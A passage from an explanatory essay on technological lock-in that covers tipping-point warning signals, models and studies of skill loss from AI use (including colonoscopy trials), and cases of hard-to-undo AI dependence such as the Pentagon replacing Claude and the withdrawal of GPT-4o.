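| | Cables picked as historic | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
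| Computer model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

The diplomats' labels helped identify historic cables. A cable chosen at random had about 1 chance in 1,900 of being historic, and one with a high score had about 1 in 45. But high scores were still wrong 98% of the time, because historic cables were so rare. The computer's picks were right 13.5% of the time. That figure is probably too low, since 83 of its 173 mistakes concerned the same subjects as cables the historians chose, and the historians had no reason to include every cable on a subject.

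Connelly blamed the many mistaken high scores on a "narcissism of the present". The missed cables are a greater problem for anyone trying to detect lock-in. The computer gave a score near the bottom to a cable from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and filed as an administrative matter, but historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights. The choice of 32-bit internet addresses was a similarly routine decision.

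The diplomats were not trying to predict what historians would think, so people asked to make that prediction might have done better. But the philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that even a perfect observer of the present would fail at this, because an event's importance depends partly on what happens afterwards.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Some scientists look for warnings in measurements instead of in people's judgment. A system near a tipping point, a threshold past which its own feedback moves it to a new state, often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and when the bowl is flat it doesn't return at all.

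The simplest model of it is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

where x(t) is the system's distance from its usual level in period t, and φ is the fraction of that distance that remains one period later. The noise is a random shock in each period, unrelated to the ones before. If the variance (the average squared distance) is V and the variance of the noise is s², the variance in the next period is φ²V + s². In the long run the two are equal, so V = s²/(1 − φ²).

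| φ | Periods for a shock to fade by 75% | Variance, if the noise has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 138 | 50.3 |

Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the variance about fourfold. It also raises the correlation between each reading and the next (the autocorrelation), which equals φ in this model. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) uses a similar example to explain why both should increase before a tipping point. Someone monitoring the system can therefore look for these increases in ordinary fluctuations without waiting for a large shock.

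The method needs a lot of data. With *n* readings, the typical error in an estimate of φ is about √((1 − φ²)/*n*). Twenty annual readings of a system whose true φ is 0.5 could easily give an estimate anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, which covers most of the range that matters. Two years of daily readings would usually put it between 0.44 and 0.56. Viblanc, Huchard and colleagues (2025), in *Science at Risk*, note that the signals become less reliable as records get shorter. In their best example, a long record of whaling, changes in whales' body size, together with the catches, gave signals up to 40 years before the populations collapsed.

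Slow recovery is a warning sign only of changes that build up gradually. A sudden shock, such as a wave of panic buying or an unexpected ban in a market, can push a system into a new state before its recovery slows.

Researchers can easily overrate the method if they test it only on systems that collapsed, as *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains. Some systems cross a threshold by chance, usually after several random steps in the same direction in quick succession. Such a run raises the measured autocorrelation even though the system was never recovering more slowly. If researchers study the system because it collapsed, this rise will seem to have predicted the collapse. A fair test also has to include similar systems that did not collapse.

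The signals have failed in several tests. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, examined brain recordings from 28 people and found no sign of critical slowing down before 105 seizures. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) reports that autocorrelation never trended upward before a tipping point in a cloud cover system, and that variance trended upward for only one variable.

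### A test on used electric cars

The most relevant test for technology is *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025), which used daily data from Auto Trader, the UK's largest car-selling website, from the start of 2018 to July 2023. The researchers measured the share of advert views that went to electric cars. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars. The researchers treated petrol and diesel cars as the settled state of the market and looked for signs that this state was weakening.

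Interest in electric cars jumped five times. Two jumps followed government announcements in 2020 about banning new petrol cars, one followed a fuel shortage in 2021, and two followed rises in fuel prices in 2022. The time it took for interest to fall 75% of the way back increased more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022, about as much as it would if φ rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

Boulton and colleagues also calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving two-year window, and both rose. On a scale where 1 means a constant rise and −1 a constant fall, the trends were 0.76 and 0.89. When they shuffled the data 10,000 times, only 1.6% of the shuffled versions had as strong a trend in autocorrelation, and fewer than 0.1% did in variance. For cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000, the share of views started to rise quickly in December 2022, which they took as evidence that this part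 of the market might have tipped. Most of the trends for separate price ranges were too weak to rule out chance.

In the published reviews, the referee Lennart Baumgärtner pointed out that a single jump affects every two-year window that includes it, and he doubted that shuffling the data was a strong enough test. Another referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to conclude from a few slow recoveries that the market would switch to electric cars. Boulton and colleagues agreed that five events were too few to establish a trend and that the jumps broke the method's assumption of random noise. They toned down their claim that some price ranges had tipped, but they kept the main finding because they still found it when they changed the length of the window and the way they smoothed the data.

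The jumps also had different causes. The first two followed announcements that were in the news for a few days, while the 2022 jump came when fuel stayed expensive for weeks. Interest may have taken longer to fade in 2022 because the shock lasted longer, even if the market was no less stable. The rapid growth of 2023 also has an ordinary explanation, since many electric cars came off three-year leases that spring and prices fell.

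Sales have moved in the direction the study suggested. Battery-electric cars made up 2.5% of used-car sales in the UK in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025, according to Finance Connect's *EVs power used car market to third year of growth* (2026). Their share reached 5.5% in the second quarter of 2026, although SMMT's *Used car market returns to growth as EV sales accelerate* (2026) shows that petrol and diesel cars still made up almost nine in ten. In November, Allan (2026), in *EVs lead the charge as used car market grows*, reported that used electric sales had risen by almost a quarter. But steady growth driven by falling prices would have produced much the same figures so far. Boulton and colleagues define the tipping point as the moment when one more buyer sets off a chain that ends with most people switching, which nobody can confirm until most people have switched.

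### Close to change, or unable to go back?

A slow recovery from a disturbance is a sign that the present state is becoming less stable. Two simple models show why it can't indicate whether people could return from the next state.

In the first model, a product spreads by imitation and its use changes at the rate *rx* − *x*², where *x* is the level of use and *r* is the rate at which users win over others minus the rate at which they give the product up. While *r* is below zero, any burst of interest dies out, more slowly the closer *r* is to zero. When *r* is above zero, use settles at *x* = *r*. If a tax later pushes *r* below zero again, use falls back to nothing. The system slowed down before the change, even though the change was completely reversible.

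In the second model, *x* changes at the rate *r* + *x* − *x*³, where *r* is outside pressure such as a price difference. When *r* is near zero the system is bistable, meaning it can rest in either of two states depending on its history. If it starts in the lower state and *r* slowly rises, it jumps to the upper one when *r* passes about 0.385. Reducing *r* to 0.38 doesn't bring it back, because it returns only when *r* falls below −0.385. Recovery slows down before the jump in this model too, so someone watching the autocorrelation rise could not tell which model applied. The distance between the two thresholds is a rough measure of how hard the jump is to reverse.

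The IEA's forecast for 2017 caused the same confusion, because many people read it as a date after which nothing could be undone.

The method also works better for the end of a lock-in than for the beginning. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, nothing pulls the leader back towards an even split while the market is open, so φ is 1 from the start and cannot rise to give a warning. Boulton and colleagues looked for the end of an old lock-in, so they call their signals "opportunity" signals.

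A more direct test is to remove the pressure and see whether people go back. Germany ended its subsidy for buying electric cars in December 2023, and sales of new electric cars fell by about 27% the next year, so its market had not passed a point of no return. Norway began charging value-added tax on more expensive electric cars in 2023, but the electric share of new car sales kept rising, from 79% in 2022 to 89% in 2024. But Norway still taxed petrol cars heavily, so its drivers had less reason to go back than German drivers did.

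## Loss of skill: when people can no longer work without AI

German drivers could go back to petrol cars when the subsidy ended, because driving an electric car had not made them worse at driving a petrol one. People who stop using AI may find that they have lost some of the ability to do the work alone. Starting to use AI is very easy, but this loss makes stopping harder the longer they use it. In Arthur's model, people stay with a technology because others use it, but lost skill could keep someone using a technology even if nobody else did.

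### Experts who adopt AI and cannot return

The Oxford mathematician Renaud Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, built a model of this. Everyone does the same job, either alone or with AI. People who work alone earn an amount equal to their skill, which runs from 0 to 1, so a full expert earns 1. AI users earn *b*, whatever their skill. Skill changes at these rates:

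working alone: λ(1 − *s*)

using AI: −λ*s*

Here *s* is a person's skill and λ is how fast skills adjust. From time to time each person looks at one other, chosen at random. If the other works the opposite way, the first person copies them with probability

½ + 0.4 × (the other's earnings − their own)

People copy others without working out what they would earn by doing the same, so an AI user who copies a skilled colleague working without AI gives up the AI without gaining the colleague's skill.

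As an illustration, Lambiotte supposes that people reconsider about once a week and that skills adjust over about five weeks, which makes λ 0.2 per week. If AI is worth 0.6, the cost of leaving it for one person is:

| Weeks of AI use | Skill left | Weeks of practice to match AI again | Earnings lost meanwhile, in weeks of expert pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
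| 10 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The person can stop using AI cheaply only for about the first two and a half weeks, until their skill falls to 0.6. The cost of stopping levels off at about 1.2 weeks of pay, because by then they have no skill left to lose.

A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1. When *b* is below 1, the few AI users earn less than the experts, and people copy higher earners more often than lower ones.

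Going back to working without AI is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI, nobody has any skill left, and a few people try working alone. Everyone they look at uses AI, and they copy about half the time, so they return to AI after two weeks on average. Their average skill over that time is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. If AI is worth more than that, fewer people join them than go back to AI. The least skilled tend to go back first, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.32. The population therefore adopts AI when *b* rises above 1 and abandons it only when *b* falls below 0.32. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1.

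A return to working without AI depends on how fast people relearn, and doubling that speed raises the lower threshold to 0.49. The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold. Training for people who want to work without AI again would therefore do more to keep a return possible than software that slows forgetting.

### A temporary advantage with a lasting effect

Lambiotte also tested what happens when AI is better or cheaper only temporarily. In this version, a few people always choose at random, which narrows the bistable range to between 0.48 and 0.82. The benefit starts at 0.6, and few people use AI. The benefit then jumps to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later returns to 0.6.

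If the good period lasted 15 weeks, people went back to working alone in all 20 simulations. If it lasted 16 weeks, 30% of the populations stayed with AI, and from 17 weeks all of them did. The AI was then worth exactly as much as at the start, but people who had once earned about 1 were earning about 0.6. When skills eroded twice as fast, people got stuck after about 13 weeks, and when they eroded half as fast, after about 21.

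The trap depends on people not looking ahead. Someone with no skill left would lose 1.2 weeks of pay by relearning and could then earn up to 0.4 weeks' pay more every week, so anybody who knew this would relearn. But if skills adjusted over five years instead of five weeks, relearning would cost more than a year's pay, which few workers could afford. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data and lists forward-looking decisions among the things to add to it.

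### Two populations that look the same

In Lambiotte's model, knowing how many people use AI and how skilled they are on average is not enough to tell whether a population is becoming dependent on it, though people would probably ask for those two figures. The table shows two populations of 1,000 people, in which everyone is either fully skilled or unskilled and AI is worth 0.6. The outcomes follow from the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations.

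| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 700 | 700 |
| Skilled AI users | 300 | 480 |
| People working alone | 300 | 300 |
| Skilled people working alone | 300 | 120 |
| Average skill | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Outcome | Everyone works alone | Everyone uses AI |

In the first population, everyone who works alone earns 1, so AI users copy them. In the second, people working alone earn 0.4 on average, less than the AI users. These AI users have plenty of skill, but it doesn't show in their earnings, and it fades as they keep using AI. In this example, the same skill affects the outcome about three times as much in someone who works alone as in an AI user.

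In one set of simulations, always guessing the more common outcome was right 55% of the time, and a rule based on average skill was right 81% of the time. Lambiotte reached 97% by tracking adoption, the average skill of each group and the spread of skill among people working alone. The spread matters because the least skilled people take up AI first, which makes those still working alone look more skilled on average. To tell which way a population was heading, researchers would therefore have to test AI users and non-users separately, both without AI.

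Adoption figures also lag. When Lambiotte raised *b* steadily from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years, low adoption stopped being stable at 0.82, but AI use did not reach half the population until about 29 weeks later, when *b* was 1.11.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a separate model, which adds a penalty for AI users whose work becomes too much alike. In the simplest version, adoption jumps when AI's benefit passes about 0.925 and collapses only when it falls below about 0.325. If people stick with one way of working for long enough to gain or lose skill, these thresholds move closer together, to 0.96 and 0.79. But the population can then split into experts and people who can do little without AI, even if its average skill is the same as that of a population in which everybody is middling. In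 the model, more varied AI output could also make adoption harder to reverse, because it removes the penalty that limited adoption. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, since both assume nearly the same rules for learning, forgetting and copying.

### A threshold at 0.85?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, made a more alarming prediction. They modelled a society's average capability, *H*, and the share of its work that it delegates to AI, *D*:

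rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

In Park and colleagues' model, people learn only from work they do themselves, and learn faster if they already know something. They forget in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when AI's capability exceeds their own, and this happens faster when other people delegate too. An AI capability of 1 matches a human expert. In simulations of 100 people, their average capability was 0.59 when AI's was 0.85, and 0.16 when AI's was 0.90. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold for AI capability near 0.85, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions. They scored GPT-4 at 0.86 by March 2023, based on professional exams and similar tests, though they call such scores upper bounds.

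The threshold is a numerical estimate, taken as the steepest point of the simulated decline. In the equations without random variation, a society that works without AI stays stable until *K* reaches 1.

They also fitted the forgetting rate, β, to four skills:

| Skill | Loss | Period | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
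| Finding one's way | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Flying an airliner | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each β is −ln(1 − loss) divided by the period. One measurement always yields one β, so these fits could not have failed, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fits have no degrees of freedom. Two of the losses are also rough conversions. The 30% comes from a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory, and the 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain simulator tasks, not an average loss of skill.

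Their test on school results is stronger. With three parameters, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But they used internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and the scores end before most pupils had used generative AI. We may learn something about phones and the internet from the result, but we can't use it to locate a threshold for AI. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

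They also claim that a society that had delegated its work for a decade would need centuries to recover. The equation does not support this. If AI vanished and *H* were zero, capability would grow slowly at first and then faster, reaching half its maximum after about 4.6/α units of time. That is only about twice as long as it would then take to go from half to nine-tenths. Their remedy, one AI-free day in five, is also weaker than it sounds. They report that it preserves 92% more capability, but this means 0.31 instead of 0.16, which is less than a third of full skill.

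They suggest watching for critical slowing down, which would take frequent tests of unaided skill over a long period.

### When checking the work costs too much

People can also become dependent on AI through competition, before they have lost any skill. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two consultants both check what AI writes for them, and both do well. One could then stop checking, take on more work and win the other's clients. The other would have to stop checking too, and both would end up worse off than when both checked. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in.

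Hila also changes Arthur's formula so that AI's appeal to a user is the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain from compatibility that grows with the number of other users. Past some level of adoption, quality falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose the effort is 1, and each new user adds 0.10 to the gain from compatibility and takes 0.04 off quality. AI's appeal then rises by 0.06 with each new user while the work gets worse, so rising adoption would look like success.

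Hila has no data, and also thinks a mixed outcome is plausible, in which a minority keeps checking. Employers and professional bodies could change the incentives by requiring people to disclose and verify AI work.

### What happened to the doctors

The best evidence on skilled workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If the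 fall was real, doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

Zhou warns that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors were also still using AI in other examinations, so the study could not show whether their skill would return if they stopped.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

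| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. Six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. They suggest that the loss of skill among the Polish doctors may fade once doctors stop using AI.

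That is possible, but the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped those doctors, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), supports the same conclusion as the Norwegian one. A hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the better doctors improved. The experience doctors gained over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

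Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, grades the medical evidence by strength. He rates the Polish result as a "signal", his label for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

### Students and short experiments

In a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did better during practice, but then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students were still learning the material, so the trial measured skill they failed to gain more than skill they lost.

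Shorter experiments have had conflicting results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people who had AI for 12 fraction problems and then lost it went on to solve fewer problems, and skip more, than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI's help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But a randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm after AI was removed, and participants with less education did slightly better for having used it.

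*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these trials, along with one in which programmers who had AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It concludes that the trials do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Most tested people right after the AI was taken away. Hardly any have measured how fast people recover with practice, and in Lambiotte's model that speed determines whether a population can return to working without AI.

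### Skills that nobody needs

Losing a skill does not always matter. Few people regret that shop assistants no longer add up long columns of figures by hand, and hardly anyone would go back even if it were free, so by the test for lock-in they are not locked in. In Lambiotte's model, if *b* stays above 1, AI users earn more than experts ever did, so losing the skill does not leave them worse off. AI is also improving quickly, so for many tasks *b* may never come back down. Losing a skill does matter if prices rise, a supplier withdraws a product or a service fails, or if people need the skill to notice when AI is wrong.

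Calculators almost never give a wrong answer, so few people need arithmetic to check them. AI systems do make mistakes. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even doctors trained to use AI were misled. The experiments show that checking AI is hard, but they don't show that using AI had made the doctors worse at checking it.

People may also spend the time they save on learning something more useful. Park and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated people two skills. When AI could do only one, and people put all the time they saved into the other, their overall capability rose modestly. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed, largely because Park and colleagues assumed that people stop practising whatever they delegate. Lambiotte found much less lock-in if skilled people get more out of AI. When AI users'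 payoff also included 40% of their own skill, the bistable range narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05.

The aviation industry decided long ago that pilots must still be able to fly by hand, because an autopilot can fail in the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. Hospitals could also leave AI off in some examinations, as the Polish and Japanese ones did. They would then learn each year how well their doctors still manage without it.

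## Suppliers, data centres and released models: what is already hard to undo in AI

Most organisations learn how hard it is to work without AI only when someone takes it away. This has now happened several times, and these cases are better evidence of the difficulty than any estimate.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In late 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first AI company to win approval for the Pentagon's classified networks. Military staff used Claude there to search and summarise large amounts of information, partly through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. By February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had models on the military's unclassified systems, but Claude was still the only model on the classified ones. A senior official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs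 into major dilemma* (2026) that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed this dependence only when they fell out with the supplier, though anyone who counted the approved models could have spotted it sooner. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted the terms to allow any lawful use. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, on the "whoa moment" when the leadership realised it had no alternative.

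Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's formal finding that Claude was a supply-chain risk to 3 March. On 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months because the department still needed it.

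Forecasts of how long the Pentagon would take to remove Claude ranged from minutes to a year and a half. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was simple. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected the military to wait three months or longer for a comparable tool on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

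These forecasts differed partly because they covered different jobs. Installing another model is quick, but Palantir had built some of Maven's workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose the agents they had made to sift data. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others put off switching because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle their dispute. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worried that people who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong might keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

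On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work. It had finished moving Maven months earlier and expected to finish the rest by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The removal therefore took about seven months at most, longer than the order allowed but much less than Saunders had predicted for certification alone.

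Replacing Claude probably became easier during those months because the alternatives improved, just as replacing coal became easier when solar panels got cheaper. In March one contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy, and neither put a price on it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not let people build agents or connect it to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of what losing Claude itself meant.

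The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, and Michael said its earlier reliance on one company was a mistake regardless of the dispute. In September a federal appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. If Anthropic won, the military could presumably use Claude again without becoming as dependent on it as before.

The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir has meanwhile grown. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A platform that lets users switch models makes each model easier to drop, but it also gives them a reason to stay on the platform, and each old system the Pentagon retires leaves it with fewer to return to. European defence ministries are already looking for alternatives,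 according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026). It will be easiest for them to choose one before they move their data and staff onto Maven.

### Models that vanish overnight

Unlike the Pentagon, which had months to prepare, ChatGPT users had no notice when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many of them had been talking to for over a year. Some had built their work around how it behaved, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week.

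OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' warning. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, since free users could not choose it. If one user in twenty was paying, about 2% of those who could choose the model did so each day. Some of them protested, but OpenAI went ahead.

Most of these users were not locked in, because they would have kept GPT-4o even if switching had been effortless. Their problem was that one company could take it away. The episode is better evidence about OpenAI, which could not withdraw a popular model immediately in August but could do so six months later, after most people had moved to newer ones.

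Outages and bans can show what happens when people lose a tool and have no replacement. Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Their first study, of more than 8,000 people, found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block increased. A later version, of more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks.

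The two versions disagree too much for either to give a dependable figure for the cost of going without. They also date from a time when AI wrote little of anybody's code, so a ban today would presumably cost more. In finance, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. An outage of a few hours shows how much people use a service, but most users wait for it to return, so it doesn't show what they would pay to replace it or how well they would cope after a year without it.

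### Files that nobody can recall

GPT-4o's admirers could not run the model themselves because OpenAI kept its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on its own computers. Some other companies publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download them and run the model, and the publisher cannot switch it off.

Companies have tried to withdraw model weights that were already public, but copies stayed available. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and in July it released the next version openly. Researchers found images of child abuse in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. In August 2024 the company Runway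 deleted its copy from the main site for sharing models, but other users had already saved the model, and a copy soon appeared on the same site.

Released weights are as hard to recall as CFCs already in the air, and unlike CFCs, they do not break down over time. They become less useful as most people move on to better models, but someone who wants to do harm can keep using an old model that is good enough for the purpose.

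China's government made the same distinction in its draft export rules of 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. It exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, and a rule against exporting those files would have had little effect. The last easy chance to keep weights from spreading is therefore just before publication, and the developer usually decides alone whether to publish.

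Released models, however, reduce the risk of depending on a single supplier. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the maker closes, raises its prices or falls out with the firm's government, and several companies can compete to host it. The Pentagon's replacements for Claude included open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, people who liked the model could have kept using it indefinitely.

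Two Republican chairs of US House committees reported on 20 November that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

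"Years" seems too long for a single firm, because the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months despite its security reviews. A firm that has customised a Chinese model would have to repeat that work on another one, but it would still have its own data and tests. The estimate is more plausible for the whole economy. Hegseth could order one department to stop using Claude and ask its contractors to report what they used, but nobody has a list of every firm that has downloaded a Chinese model, and a company may not know which model is inside the software it buys.

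Holding a model's weights also does not guarantee access to the next version. Under the Chinese draft, open-source exports would need a simplified licence, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. An American firm using a Chinese model could therefore lose access to later ones, and models are improving so fast that this might push it to switch within a year or two anyway.

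### Data centres and debt

The companies that build AI data centres used to pay for them mostly out of profits, but now they also borrow heavily. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this borrowing adds to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. If the AI company runs short of money, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment.

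Much of this money goes on equipment with a short life. Microsoft said that about two-thirds of its $37.5 billion of capital spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on such equipment, mainly chips. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was moving so quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic.

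That makes the lock-in weaker than it was for power stations. The table shows how much capacity would be left if companies stopped buying today, assuming chips last five years and power stations forty.

| Years after buying stops | Chips, if purchases had been steady | Chips, if purchases had doubled every year | Power stations, if construction had been steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 98% |
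| 2 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% | 93% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% | 90% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

If no new AI chips were added and each lasted exactly five years, most of the stock would still be working after three years, because rapid growth keeps it young, but none would be left after five. In practice, chips don't all fail at five years, and owners can run old ones for longer. Even so, owners must decide every few years whether to replace their AI hardware, whereas a new coal plant commits its owner to decades of operation and emissions.

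During those few years, the owner has as little reason to switch the chips off as the owner of an old coal plant has to close it. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, last five years and use $1,000 of electricity a year, they must earn $9,000 a year to justify the purchase but only $1,000 a year to be worth running. A collapse in the price of AI services would therefore ruin some lenders but take little AI out of use. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new owners bought the optical fibre cheaply and kept using it.

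Other parts of a data centre last much longer. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI making up about 70% of it. Buildings and grid connections can serve other kinds of computing, so they don't tie anyone to AI in particular. But a gas-fired power station built to supply data centres adds to committed emissions whether or not anyone still wants the AI.

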